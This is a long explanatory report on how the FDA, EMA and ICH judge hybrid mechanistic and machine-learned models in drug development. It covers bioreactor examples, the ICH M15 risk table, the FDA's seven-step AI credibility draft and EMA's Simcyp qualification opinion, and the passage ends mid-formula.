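# How regulators validated hybrid mechanistic and learned models, and lessons for AI assurance

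## Hybrid models and why regulators have to judge them

A hybrid model combines equations that describe how a system works with a component fitted to data, and the two together produce one output. Engineers and pharmacologists use hybrid models to predict how crystals form in a tank, how fast a patient clears a drug or how much protein a cell culture will yield. Regulators have to judge these models because companies submit the predictions as evidence. A simulated drug interaction may replace a trial in volunteers, and a software estimate of a medicine's quality may replace a laboratory test. An official who did not build the model then has to decide whether the prediction is good enough to rely on.

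### Mechanistic, learned and hybrid models

A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells grow and make a product, such as an antibody. Let X be the mass of living cells in each litre. The cells multiply at a rate μ and die at a rate k, both per hour, so the cell mass changes at the speed

dX/dt = (μ − k)X

The culture grows when μ is larger than k and shrinks when μ is smaller. Fonseca, Laubenbacher and Böttcher (2026) use this equation as a test case in *Learning dynamical systems with biochemically informed neural ordinary differential equations*. They set the maximum growth rate to 0.86 per hour and the death rate to 0.03 per hour. At those values, a well-fed culture doubles about every 50 minutes, and a starved one loses about 3% of its mass an hour.

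Treating k as a constant is often acceptable. The growth rate μ is harder to simplify because it depends on nutrients, temperature, acidity and the condition of the cells. The type of model depends on how μ is obtained.

In a **mechanistic model**, the equations describe how the system works. For example, a modeller might calculate the cells' growth rate, μ, from the Monod equation, μ = μmax · S/(S + K), where μmax is the maximum growth rate, S is the concentration of the nutrient and K is the concentration at which the cells grow at half their maximum rate. Every symbol has a physical meaning, so a biologist who doubts a value can measure it.

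A **learned component** is a part of a model whose form or values come from fitting data. It can be as simple as a straight-line regression or as flexible as a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the data. A wholly learned model of the bioreactor would replace the equation above with a network that takes in the current readings and returns dX/dt directly, without separate terms for growth and death.

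A **hybrid model** keeps the equation and uses the network to supply μ. The network takes inputs such as nutrient concentration and temperature and returns a growth rate. The equation subtracts k from that rate, multiplies the result by X and projects the culture forward in time. Because μ can't be measured directly, the developer trains the network indirectly. The developer runs the whole equation forward, compares the predicted X with the measured X, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference, and repeats the process. Fonseca and colleagues went further and used networks to supply both the growth and the death term.

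In *Hybrid deep modeling of a CHO-K1 fed-batch process* (2023), Pinto, Ramos and colleagues built a full-sized hybrid model at a Portuguese university and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. They had data from 24 runs of hamster ovary cells, which are the standard cells for making antibodies. Each run lasted about 12 days in a 250-millilitre vessel. They tracked 30 quantities, from cell count to amino acids. A neural network supplied the rate at which the cells made or used up each quantity, and mass balances (equations that account for everything entering and diluting the tank) supplied the rest of the model.

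One formula covers all three kinds of model. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, write it as

dy/dt = f(y, ψ, NN(z; φ), t)

Here y is the state of the system (X in the bioreactor), ψ contains the mechanistic constants (k), and NN is a neural network with inputs z and weights φ. The model is mechanistic if it has no network and purely learned if the network makes up all of f. The European Medicines Agency sorts models in much the same way in its *Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models* (2024), which lists mechanistic models, empirical models, and "hybrid or semi-empirical models".

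### Ways of joining the parts

Engineers often classify hybrids by how their parts are connected, as serial, parallel or nested. Classifying them by what the learned part does is more useful for judging a model, and three roles are common.

**A learned term inside the equations.** The bioreactor with a network for μ belongs here. So do several models of drug crystallisation that Pickles, Xiouras and colleagues (2026) review in *Bridging data and theory*. In one of them a network replaced the terms for the birth and growth of crystals, inside an equation that tracks how many crystals of each size the tank contains. As few as seven experimental batches were enough to train it. A network can also sit beside an existing term instead of replacing it. Baran and Gaburro (2026), in *Hybrid mechanistic–machine learning PK/PD models with digital biomarkers*, give the example of a drug leaving the body:

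dA/dt = −(CL/V)·A + f_NN

A is the amount of drug in the body, CL is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The network f_NN accounts for whatever the simple elimination term leaves out.

With **a learned correction to the output**, the mechanistic model runs unchanged and a learned part adjusts its answer afterwards. Baran and Gaburro describe a case with iohexol, a contrast agent that doctors also use to measure kidney function. A conventional model estimated each patient's clearance from a few blood samples. The researchers then used two machine-learning regressions to predict the likely error in the estimate and corrected for it, which reduced the bias significantly. A reviewer can compare the prediction before and after the correction and ask why the correction is as large as it is. But because the correction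 is applied after the mechanistic model has run, the corrected answer can break a law that the model's equations satisfied, such as conservation of mass, unless the developer adds a constraint.

Some mechanistic models run too slowly for a control system that needs an answer in seconds. The developer can replace such a model with a network by running the model many times in advance and training the network to reproduce its results. In one crystallisation study that Pickles and colleagues discuss, a network trained on about 1,800 simulated runs cut the time for each control calculation by several orders of magnitude. The network does not contain the mechanistic equations, which shape its output only through the training data. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the simulation matches the real process, and separate evidence that the network matches the simulation.

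### What developers gain, and what can go wrong

Developers want hybrids mainly because data are hard to obtain; a single batch of cell culture can take two weeks. A hybrid needs less data because it does not have to learn what its equations already contain. Equations that hold at 60 °C also usually hold at 70 °C, whereas a purely learned model trained only at 60 °C has no data to support its predictions at the higher temperature.

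In *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics*, Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) tested a hybrid model of a reactor that turns methyl methacrylate into plastic. The hybrid kept the mass balances and learned only the concentration of radicals, the reactive molecules that drive the reaction. They trained it on two noisy batches of 25 measurements each, run at temperatures drawn from 55 and 60 °C. They then used it to predict the fraction of raw material converted, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a new recipe at 70 °C. The hybrid's typical error was 0.013, compared with 0.31 for a purely learned model in continuous time and 0.68 for a network that predicted one time step after another.

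The gap is very large, but the test favoured the hybrid. All the data came from a simulator, and the hybrid kept some of that simulator's own equations, including the way reaction speed depends on temperature, so its physics was correct by construction. Pickles and colleagues criticise the same circularity in crystallisation research, where the model that supplies the training physics is often also used in place of the real plant. They found no hybrid study that had demonstrated robust scale-up from the laboratory with experimental validation. They also judge that hybrids extrapolate less reliably than purely mechanistic models wherever the reaction rates are well understood. Pinto and colleagues, summarising earlier work on cell cultures, report that correct prior knowledge generally improves a hybrid, while incorrect assumptions about reaction rates can make it worse. A hybrid's better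 extrapolation therefore comes from its mechanistic part and depends on how accurate that part is.

Regulators worry that a hybrid model may fit the data well for the wrong reason. Measurements of X alone fix only the difference μ − k. Suppose the true death rate k is 0.03 and the developer has set it to 0.05. Training will push μ up by 0.02, the predicted curve will match the data just as well as it would with the correct death rate, and nobody will notice the error until something changes one rate without the other. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) makes the general point that the learned component "can absorb errors in the mechanistic part".

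A flexible model can also overfit, matching chance patterns in its training data and then failing on new cases. Baran and Gaburro warn that adding a learned layer will probably cause this when the sample is small and the mechanistic model already fits well.

### Who judges the models, and where

Three bodies matter most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union; its scientific committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission grants the licence. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is a forum, not an approving body, in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical guidelines so that a company does not have to satisfy different rules in every region.

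ICH's M15 guideline shows how the three fit together. It covers "model-informed drug development", the use of simulation to answer questions about a drug. According to ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an expert working group drafts the text, the regulators comment, and ICH recommends the final draft to them for adoption. In MHRA's *ICH M15 Model Informed Drug Development (MIDD) Guideline* (2025), an assessor at the British medicines regulator describes taking part in the drafting, so some of the people who wrote the guideline also assess work against it. ICH adopted M15 on 29 January 2026. The FDA then announced it as final guidance for industry, and it came into effect in Europe on 23 July.

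M15 matters for hybrids because it covers a broad range of methods. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), the European edition, lists methods from physiologically based models of the body to artificial intelligence and machine learning, and allows them "alone or in combination". The problems it says developers should consider include knowledge gaps for mechanistic models and overfitting for machine-learned ones, and a hybrid can have both.

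Regulators also look at models in two places, the dossier and the factory. Before approval, a company submits a dossier describing the medicine, the evidence for it and how the company makes it. Assessors read the dossier, and their approval covers what it contains. Separately, inspectors visit the factory to check whether it follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines.

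This division determines what a company submits to the regulator about a model that helps run a factory. The European Medicines Agency proposed in its 2024 paper on process models that the dossier include a description of the model, and validation results where the risk calls for them, while the checks on its code can stay at the plant. The same division applies to later changes. In general, a change within the scope the agency approved falls under GMP alone, while a change outside it requires a variation, which is a formal application to amend the approval. If the dossier for the bioreactor model gave a temperature range of 33 to 37 °C, a company that wanted to rely on the model at 39 °C would have to apply for a variation.

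### What regulators ask about a model

Four terms recur in almost every regulatory document on models, and the definitions here follow M15.

The **context of use** is the role and scope of the model in answering a particular question. For the bioreactor, it might be to estimate cell mass from sensor readings every hour so that operators know when to harvest, with a same-day laboratory count as a check. Removing the laboratory count would change the context of use, even though the model stayed the same, and regulators would want more evidence because more would depend on the model's estimate.

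**Verification** is checking that the code and calculations correctly carry out the intended equations. It would catch k being entered per day instead of per hour, but not a value of k that was wrong to begin with.

**Validation** is comparing the model's outputs with data and existing knowledge to see how well it performs. For the bioreactor, that means predicting X for batches not used in training and measuring the error.

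**Applicability** is whether the data and model are adequate for the intended use. A model can do well on every batch in a 250-millilitre vessel and still be unfit for a production tank, where mixing is slower and conditions vary from spot to spot.

These terms were made for single models. Engineers who have to defend a whole system often write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

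### How much of an accepted model is learned

Hybrid models vary widely in how much of them is learned from data. A bioreactor model with k fitted to a few batches and everything else taken from textbooks already contains one learned number. A Monod equation with fitted constants adds two more. Pharmacologists commonly add a statistical layer that describes how patients differ, and using a neural network for μ makes the learned part larger still.

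Most of the models that regulators have accepted are mechanistic with fitted parameters, or combine a mechanistic core with a statistical layer. Few contain a neural network. There is no good count, and the closest is a review of 560 publications by Dermawan, Chtita and Alotaiq (2026), *Global Trends in Integrating Machine Learning (ML) with Model-Informed Drug Development (MIDD)*. They found that companies use machine learning in parts of the modelling they do for regulators, but found no formal regulatory endorsement of it as a method in its own right. In manufacturing, Pickles and colleagues report that there is little consensus on how to validate complex hybrids and that acceptance still depends largely on the individual case.

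So the regulators' long experience is mostly with small learned components, and size matters in practice to a reviewer. Three fitted constants can each have a plausible range, a source and an error bar. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto examined a conventional network with 1,362 adjustable numbers, trained to imitate a simple two-variable oscillator, and found that the data constrained those numbers too weakly to calculate error bars. When they started the oscillator from a new position, the network's errors were about 12% and 14% on the two variables. A network with 32 adjustable numbers, chosen partly for how well the data constrained it, was off by about 4%.

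## Grading a model by the decision it supports

Regulators ask for more evidence when a decision depends more on the model, as with the bioreactor model after its laboratory check was removed. They do not set the amount of evidence by counting fitted parameters, although a large learned component is harder to review than a small one.

ICH's M15 guideline and the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on artificial intelligence in drug submissions set out procedures for applying this idea to medicines. Both borrow from V&V 40, a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for computer models of medical devices.

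### From devices to medicines

V&V stands for verification and validation. ASME developed the standard for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress in an implant. The developer states the question the model will help to answer, describes the model's role in answering it, and then assesses the risk of relying on the model. ICH credits V&V 40 in a footnote to its own scheme. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) includes the same three steps and notes that ASME developed them specifically for physics-based models of devices.

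The steps transfer easily because they concern the decision a model supports, and a wrong answer can harm a patient whether it came from a stress equation or a neural network. The tests a model needs, however, depend on how it works. The FDA wrote a detailed list for AI models, while ICH kept to general recommendations that fit any method.

ICH wanted a common scheme because nearly a dozen of its guidelines dealt with some aspect of modelling but none set out general principles, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*. Companies could not be sure that regulators around the world would accept the same work, and the quality of their submissions varied. A discussion group took up the problem in May 2020, almost six years before ICH adopted M15.

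### The M15 assessment table

M15 centres on a table that the developer fills in and shows to the regulator, once when planning the work and again when submitting the results. An invented case illustrates the rows. A company has tested a medicine in adults and wants approval for adolescents. Its hybrid model combines equations for how the drug moves through the body with a small neural network that estimates each patient's clearance from weight, age and kidney function. The company also has blood samples from 15 adolescents who took the drug.

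The **question of interest** is the question the modelling should help answer. Here it might be "Which dose gives 12- to 17-year-olds the same exposure to the drug as adults?" A company with several questions should fill in a separate table for each.

Under **context of use**, the developer describes the model, its role and scope, the data behind it, and any other evidence that bears on the question. Here, the adult trials are the data behind the model and the 15 adolescents are the other evidence. Listing the two separately helps a reviewer spot double counting. If the company had also trained the network on the adolescents' samples, those samples would no longer be an independent check.

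**Model influence** is how much weight the model's results carry in the decision, relative to other information. The developer rates it low, medium or high and justifies the rating. According to ICH, influence is generally high when the model is the only source of support. Considerable evidence from other sources can lower the rating to medium or low. For example, data from fifteen adolescents might justify a medium rating.

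The developer rates the **consequence of a wrong decision** by combining how severe the harm could be with how likely a wrong decision is to cause it. Choosing too high a dose would rate low for a drug that causes mild drowsiness and high for a toxic cancer drug.

**Model risk** combines influence and consequence. It is the most important rating in the table because it determines how thoroughly the developer must evaluate the model.

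**Model impact** measures how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators normally expect. Impact is high if a company offers a simulation when regulators would normally expect a full trial in adolescents. A model can have high influence but low impact, for example if it is the only evidence for a dose in a field where regulators routinely accept simulation for choosing doses. The impact rating informs planning and early talks with regulators, but M15 ties the amount of evaluation to model risk.

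The **technical criteria** are the tests the model has to pass. For example, the company might propose that predicted average exposure must fall within 20% of the measured average in the 15 adolescents. M15 contains no such thresholds, so the developer proposes them and explains why they suit the question and the level of risk.

In the remaining rows, the developer argues that modelling is a suitable way to answer the question, summarises how the model did against the criteria, and concludes whether the results count as evidence. The developer's own team of specialists reaches that conclusion. A footnote in the European Medicines Agency's edition explains that "assessment" in this row does not refer to anything the regulator does.

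### Why the risk belongs to the question

Model risk is low when influence and consequence are both low, and high when both are high. M15 has only a loose rule for mixed ratings. The result "may be driven by the most influential of the two items", and the developer should explain the choice.

ICH also warns against treating model risk as a property of the model. Suppose the company uses its adolescent model, unchanged, to decide whether people with severe kidney disease can take the drug. The company has no trial data in such patients, and an overdose could kill them. Influence and consequence are now both high, so model risk is high too. The evidence that was enough for the adolescents may not be enough here. A company therefore can't reuse a model's grade from one dossier in the next.

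The grade also doesn't depend on how the model works. The same table applies to mechanistic, machine-learned and hybrid models, and it has no row for how much of a model comes from fitting data. The learned part comes up later, when the developer evaluates the model and should deal with the weaknesses of each method, test how strongly the results depend on the data and assumptions, and keep the model's structure and parameters consistent with known physiology where relevant.

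The requirement to fit known physiology is useful for hybrids because a reviewer can compare the clearance values the network returns for a 45-kilogram adolescent with what pharmacologists already know about kidneys and livers in people of that size. But M15 contains no specific test of the interface between the network and the equations, where the network can mask an error in the equations. A developer who wants to check for such errors has to add that test to the technical criteria.

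### Criteria fixed in advance

A threshold means little if the developer chose it after seeing the results. ICH therefore recommends that developers write a model analysis plan first. The plan typically has an introduction, objectives, data and methods, and should include the planned evaluation and technical criteria.

ICH defines "pre-define" as documenting the plan before accessing the data or before performing the analysis, whichever suits the context of use. Documenting it before accessing the data is the stronger safeguard. If the company writes its 20% threshold before anyone has measured the adolescents' samples, nobody can tailor it to the results. Staff who have already seen the measurements may have a fair idea of which threshold the model will meet, even before they run the analysis. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask whether the company set the threshold before or after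 staff saw the data.

After the analysis, the developer writes a **model analysis report**. It has an executive summary, introduction, objectives, data and methods, results, discussion, conclusions and appendices. The developer explains why data were included or excluded, lists the assumptions, reports the estimated parameters with their uncertainty, and compares the results with each technical criterion. The developer also attaches the plan as an appendix and has to justify every departure from it. Regulators should also be able to get the data and the code. A reviewer can then compare the result with the threshold set in the plan and rerun the calculation if in doubt.

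M15 is less definite about testing on independent data. ICH encourages such testing and says it can be essential in some cases, depending on the question, the context of use and the model risk, but does not list those cases.

### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The FDA's drug centre wrote its draft after seeing more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The draft applies to AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not apply to drug discovery, or to office work such as drafting a submission. The aim is to establish a model's credibility, which the FDA defines as trust, built on evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use. The company and the agency get there in seven steps:

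1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA's approach is similar to the M15 table. Both define model risk by combining the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision, which the FDA calls "decision consequence", but the FDA does not rate model impact.

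In step 4, the draft goes well beyond M15. The company describes the model's architecture and inputs, where its data came from, who labelled the data and how, and what it did to prevent overfitting. It then tests the finished model on data not used in development, for example from another clinical trial or different production batches. If a reference method supplied the correct answers, the company reports how well that method performs. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company has to evaluate the two together.

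Machine-learning engineers often call the data they use to choose between versions of a model "validation data". The FDA calls these "tuning data" and counts them as part of development, so good results on them do not show that the model works on new cases.

The amount of detail depends on the grade. For some low-risk models the FDA may want only minimal information. For high-risk models it may request everything on the list and more, along with stricter performance criteria.

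### How other evidence lowers the grade

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical products. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in the clinic for 24 hours after a dose. Some turned out to be at low risk. For the next trial, the company wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other baseline data, and then send the low-risk participants home.

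Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants a camera system with an AI model to check the fill level of every vial. Before releasing a batch, staff also measure the volume in a representative sample.

| | Drug A: monitoring patients | Drug B: filling vials |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay in the clinic? | Do the vials meet the specification for fill volume? |
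| Other evidence in the decision | None | Measured volumes from a sample of each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home | High: a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequence is high in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the sample of vials. Under the draft, companies should rate the consequence from the question alone, regardless of how they use the model. Additional evidence can therefore reduce a model's influence but not the consequence of the decision.

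The company with Drug A could reduce the model's influence by having a doctor also assess every participant before discharge, with the power to overrule the model. The consequence would stay high, so by analogy with Drug B the risk would fall to medium at best.

If a model turns out not to be credible enough, the company can use the same remedy in step 7 by adding other evidence to reduce the model's influence. It can also test more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls that limit the risk, or change the modelling approach. If nothing works, it has to revise or abandon the context of use. A company can therefore rely less on an inadequate model instead of improving it, which is reasonable as long as the other evidence is good.

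The FDA stops both examples at step 3 because, it says, the right tests depend on details that a hypothetical case can't capture. It rates Drug A's model high-risk but doesn't say how many dangerous cases the model may miss, or how many participants the company would need to show that the model stays within that limit.

The draft also covers the period after approval. M15 has no rules for this, because the analysis it covers is usually complete when the company submits it. A model that checks vials, by contrast, runs for years, and its performance can drift as materials or equipment change. The FDA wants the manufacturer to monitor such a model using set performance measures, check it as often as the risk warrants, and define what triggers retesting. The manufacturer keeps the detailed plan in the factory's quality system and includes a summary in the application.

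### Still a draft

The FDA had not finalised the guidance by the middle of 2026. It still called the guidance a draft on its page on AI in drug development, which already lists a document from January 2026, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it in a table as "still pending finalization". In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for the technology a key priority. It now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

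At a public workshop in October 2025, an FDA official reported that 98 commenters, more than half of them from the regulated industry, had made 1,455 comments on the draft. The slides, in the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug & Biological Product Development* (2025), show that 472 of the comments concerned the seven-step framework. Common themes were the draft's scope, terminology and examples.

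The agency has also lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact in the drug centre, was less certain about FDA-wide efforts: "It's unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are."

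American and European regulators have also agreed on a much shorter set of ten common principles, which the FDA (2026) announced on 14 January 2026 after several months of joint work. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies them to AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage from laboratory studies to monitoring after sale. The principles include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, so both agencies now endorse the basic idea behind M15 and the FDA draft. A law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*, describes the principles as a basis for future guidance in both jurisdictions.

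Final guidance would not be binding either. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), the notice that announced M15 in the United States, describes the final guideline as recommendations. A company may use another approach if that approach satisfies the law.

### Would two reviewers give the same grade?

The developer proposes the grades and has an interest in low ones because they mean less work. M15's main safeguard is that the developer must justify each grade in writing, so a regulator can challenge it. The FDA says that assessing risk takes expertise and judgement from both the company and the agency, and it strongly encourages companies to discuss the assessment early.

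Neither document defines low, medium and high with numbers, and neither reports testing whether separate reviewers reach the same rating. The final ICH guideline gives more help with ratings than the 2024 draft. Eglovitch notes that it added a sentence rating a model's influence as high when the model is the sole evidence, and an instruction to consider both severity and likelihood. ICH also promised a completed example of the table in its training materials, which it was still preparing when it released the guideline.

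Drug B shows how much room remains. The FDA rates the model's influence as low because staff measure a sample from each batch. Whether that is right depends on the kind of error. If the filling machine drifts and every vial is short, the sample will reveal it. But suppose that 1% of vials are short, scattered at random through the batch, and the model passes them all. A sample of 20 vials will contain at least one short vial with probability

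1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The sample would miss the problem in more than four out of five batches. The camera system is almost the only check for scattered faults, so a careful reviewer could rate its influence as high. Combined with a high consequence, that would make the model high-risk instead of medium. The sample size and fault rate are invented, but any manufacturer could do the same calculation with real ones. That calculation would justify the rating better than the mere existence of a second check.

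Reviewers can similarly disagree about how to weigh severity against likelihood. Suppose Drug A's reaction is fatal but affects one participant in 10,000. M15 requires a single rating for the consequence but gives no formula for it. One reviewer might rate it high because the reaction is fatal, and another might rate it medium because the reaction is rare.

Reviewers who agree on both ratings can still disagree about the model's risk. In its example, the FDA rates the risk as medium for a model with low influence and a high consequence, like the one for Drug B. M15's wording is looser, so a reviewer following it could go by the higher rating and call the risk high.

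Each approach has a drawback. If the higher rating always decides, no amount of other evidence can lower the grade of a model that supports a dangerous decision, so companies have less reason to collect it. If the two ratings are averaged, the grade depends heavily on the influence rating, which the vial example shows can be too low. A sensible compromise is to let other evidence lower the grade only after the developer has shown that the evidence would catch the model's likely errors. The FDA draft partly meets this condition, since the check on the vials is an "independent verification", but it does not require the manufacturer to show how many faults the check would find.

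The choice between medium and high risk affects how much work the company has to do. The FDA describes what it may request for low-risk and high-risk models, but not for medium-risk ones. Companies can agree on the grade and the tests with the regulator before they start, as both documents encourage. Other companies learn from such an agreement only if the regulator publishes its reasoning.

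## The Simcyp drug-interaction simulator

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its reasoning on Simcyp, a commercial program that predicts how one medicine changes the amount of another in the blood. On 24 July 2025, the agency's scientific committee adopted a qualification opinion on the program, which is a regulator's formal opinion that companies may rely on a method within a stated context of use. It was EMA's first for a simulation platform, which is software that many companies use to build models of many drugs. The procedure took about two and a half years.

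### What the simulator computes

Simcyp is a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model. It represents the body as a set of organs joined by blood flow and calculates the drug's concentration in each organ over time. For an organ that only stores the drug, such as muscle, the equation is

V · dC/dt = Q · (Cin − C/P)

V is the volume of the organ, C the drug's concentration in it, Q the blood flow and Cin the drug's concentration in the arriving blood. P, the partition coefficient, is the ratio of the drug's concentration in the organ to its concentration in the blood leaving the organ. The equation is a mass balance, like the one for the bioreactor. The liver's equation has an extra term for the drug that enzymes break down there.

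V and Q describe the body, so they are the same for every drug. P and the speed of breakdown describe the drug, and scientists estimate them from laboratory experiments before anyone has taken it. The program then repeats the calculation for a virtual population whose members differ in liver size, blood flow and amount of enzyme. Simpler models treat the body as one or two abstract compartments and fit their parameters to blood samples. Those parameters have no direct physiological meaning, as *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review* points out, so these models are less reliable in situations that nobody has measured.

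### How one drug raises the level of another

Enzymes of the cytochrome P450 (CYP) family clear many medicines from the body by breaking them down. A drug that an enzyme breaks down is called its substrate. If a patient also takes an inhibitor, a drug that blocks the enzyme, the substrate builds up and may reach toxic levels.

Pharmacologists measure the build-up with the area under the curve (AUC), the substrate's concentration in the blood added up over time. They divide each person's AUC with the inhibitor by their AUC without it, then take the geometric mean of these ratios. A ratio of 1 means no interaction, and a ratio of 2 means the inhibitor doubles the AUC on average. An inhibitor is classed as weak if it raises the AUC of a sensitive substrate 1.25- to 2-fold, moderate if 2- to 5-fold, and strong if 5-fold or more.

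A simplified formula shows what the ratio depends on:

ratio = 1 / [ f/(1 + I/Ki) + (1 − f) ]

Here f is the fraction of the substrate that the enzyme clears, I is the concentration of the inhibitor, and Ki is the concentration at which the inhibitor halves the enzyme's activity. Simcyp does the same calculation in more detail, tracking the inhibitor's concentration in the liver and gut over time.

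Laboratory work may leave it unclear whether f is 0.8 or 0.9. A very strong inhibitor shuts the enzyme down completely, and the ratio becomes 1/(1 − f), which is 5 if f is 0.8 and 10 if f is 0.9. A company can easily distinguish these with one trial. With a weaker inhibitor, at I = Ki, the ratios are 1.67 and 1.82. An error in f therefore matters much less under weak inhibition, and a company that has run the trial with a strong inhibitor can predict the effects of weaker ones with some confidence.

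The formula describes competitive inhibition, in which the inhibitor binds to the enzyme reversibly. In mechanism-based inhibition, the inhibitor disables the enzyme permanently, and activity returns only as the body makes new enzyme. The prediction then depends on how fast the body replaces the enzyme and on two constants for the inhibitor: the maximum rate at which it disables the enzyme (kinact) and the concentration that produces half that rate (KI).

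### Why the developer asked for an opinion

EMA's *Guideline on the reporting of physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) modelling and simulation* (2018) came into effect in July 2019. It requires companies to use a qualified platform for decisions with a high regulatory impact, such as skipping a clinical interaction study. No platform was qualified at the time. Karen Rowland Yeo, a senior vice-president at Certara, Simcyp's developer, recalls in a post by Certara (2025) that many companies had interaction predictions rejected because the platform was not qualified. She says the burden on these companies was a driving force behind the application.

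Certara submitted its briefing document in March 2023. EMA's reviewers sent three lists of issues, met Certara after each one and ran their own analyses of the data. They opened the draft opinion to public comment in May 2025. Only two companies, Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb, commented.

### Three contexts of use

EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) covers six CYP enzymes and three contexts of use. In each context, the company has to run one clinical interaction study before it can use the simulator to predict others.

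| The new drug is | The simulator predicts | Clinical study still required | What the company may refit to that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substrate | The effect of weak and moderate inhibitors on the new drug | The new drug with a strong inhibitor of the same enzyme | The fraction that the enzyme clears (f) |
| A competitive inhibitor | The new drug's effect on other substrates | The new drug with a sensitive substrate of the same enzyme | Ki |
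| A mechanism-based inhibitor | The new drug's effect on other substrates | The new drug with a sensitive substrate of the same enzyme | kinact first, then KI if needed |

All three contexts concern average effects in healthy adults who receive the substrate by injection or by mouth on an empty stomach. The required study generally measures the worst case, so the simulator mostly predicts interactions milder than the one measured.

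Certara originally proposed four contexts of use, according to its *Initial Qualification Procedure* (2023), a reply to EMA's first questions. The fourth would have let a company waive the clinical interaction study. In January 2025, EMA was still asking how often the different prediction methods would disagree and how to weigh them when deciding whether to waive the study, according to Certara's *SAWP Discussion Meeting* (2025). The final opinion excludes any prediction that is not supported by a clinical interaction study.

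### Which parameters a company may refit

The learned part of a Simcyp model is only a few constants, which the company adjusts until the model matches clinical data. EMA sets out the order in which to do this.

The company first simulates the drug using laboratory data alone and compares the results with measured blood levels after single and repeated doses. It may then scale the drug's clearance, and the partition coefficients if it has data from intravenous dosing. The predicted AUC and peak concentration should usually be within 1.25-fold of the measured values before the company simulates the required interaction study. If the predicted and measured ratios differ by more than 1.25-fold, it may refit the constant in the last column of the table.

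Each adjustment has implications for other enzymes that the company has to address. Raising the fraction of the drug cleared by one enzyme lowers the fraction left for the others, so EMA would prefer a further interaction study, on a different enzyme, to confirm the new value. If a company changes Ki for one enzyme, it should discuss what the change implies for any others measured in the same laboratory test.

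Mechanism-based inhibition has the same problem as the bioreactor, where measurements of cell mass determined only the difference between growth and death. A single study at a single dose can't separate kinact from KI, because a higher value of one can offset a higher value of the other. Certara had adjusted only kinact and said that in its experience KI needed no adjustment. EMA replied that this would make sense if the inhibitor's concentration were far above KI, since the enzyme would then be inactivated at its maximum rate and KI would hardly matter. Certara's *Initial Qualification Procedure* (2024) records that EMA thought this unlikely, because Ki and KI were of the same order of magnitude. The final opinion lets a company fit both constants only if it has data from several dosing regimens. Novartis objected that interaction studies normally use just one.

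Bristol Myers Squibb asked EMA to relax the 1.25-fold criterion to twofold in some contexts, and Novartis asked whether the criterion applied beyond model building. EMA declined to change the text of its draft qualification opinion, which it said was meant to characterise Simcyp's performance, not to serve as general guidance (*Overview of comments received on the draft Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator*, 2025).

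The criterion is strict enough that companies will refit often. In Certara's own tests on well-known drugs, 27% of predicted AUC ratios for competitive inhibition and 31% for mechanism-based inhibition missed the measured ratio by more than 1.25-fold. Some of those misses come from chance variation in small trials, so a company that refits will sometimes fit noise. Testing against independent data would reveal this, but EMA asks for such data only "if available".

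### Measuring the simulator's error

Certara first proposed to judge Simcyp by its average error and by the share of predicted AUC ratios that fell within a set multiple of the measured ratio. The share within twofold was 98% for competitive inhibition and 97% for mechanism-based inhibition.

EMA's reviewers judged these scores insufficient because they count every study equally, however precisely it measured the ratio. A twofold margin is also too loose for small interactions, since a simulator that predicted no interaction would pass on a study with a measured ratio of 1.8.

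The reviewers had seen Certara use a Bayesian meta-analysis on six pairs of drugs, and suggested fitting a similar model to the whole collection of studies. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. This one estimates how far Simcyp's predictions tend to lie from the measurements. For each study, it assumes that

ln(measured ratio) = ln(predicted ratio) + bias + scatter

where ln is the natural logarithm. The bias is the same for all studies of one type of inhibition. The scatter varies from study to study, with a variance of

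s² + b²/n
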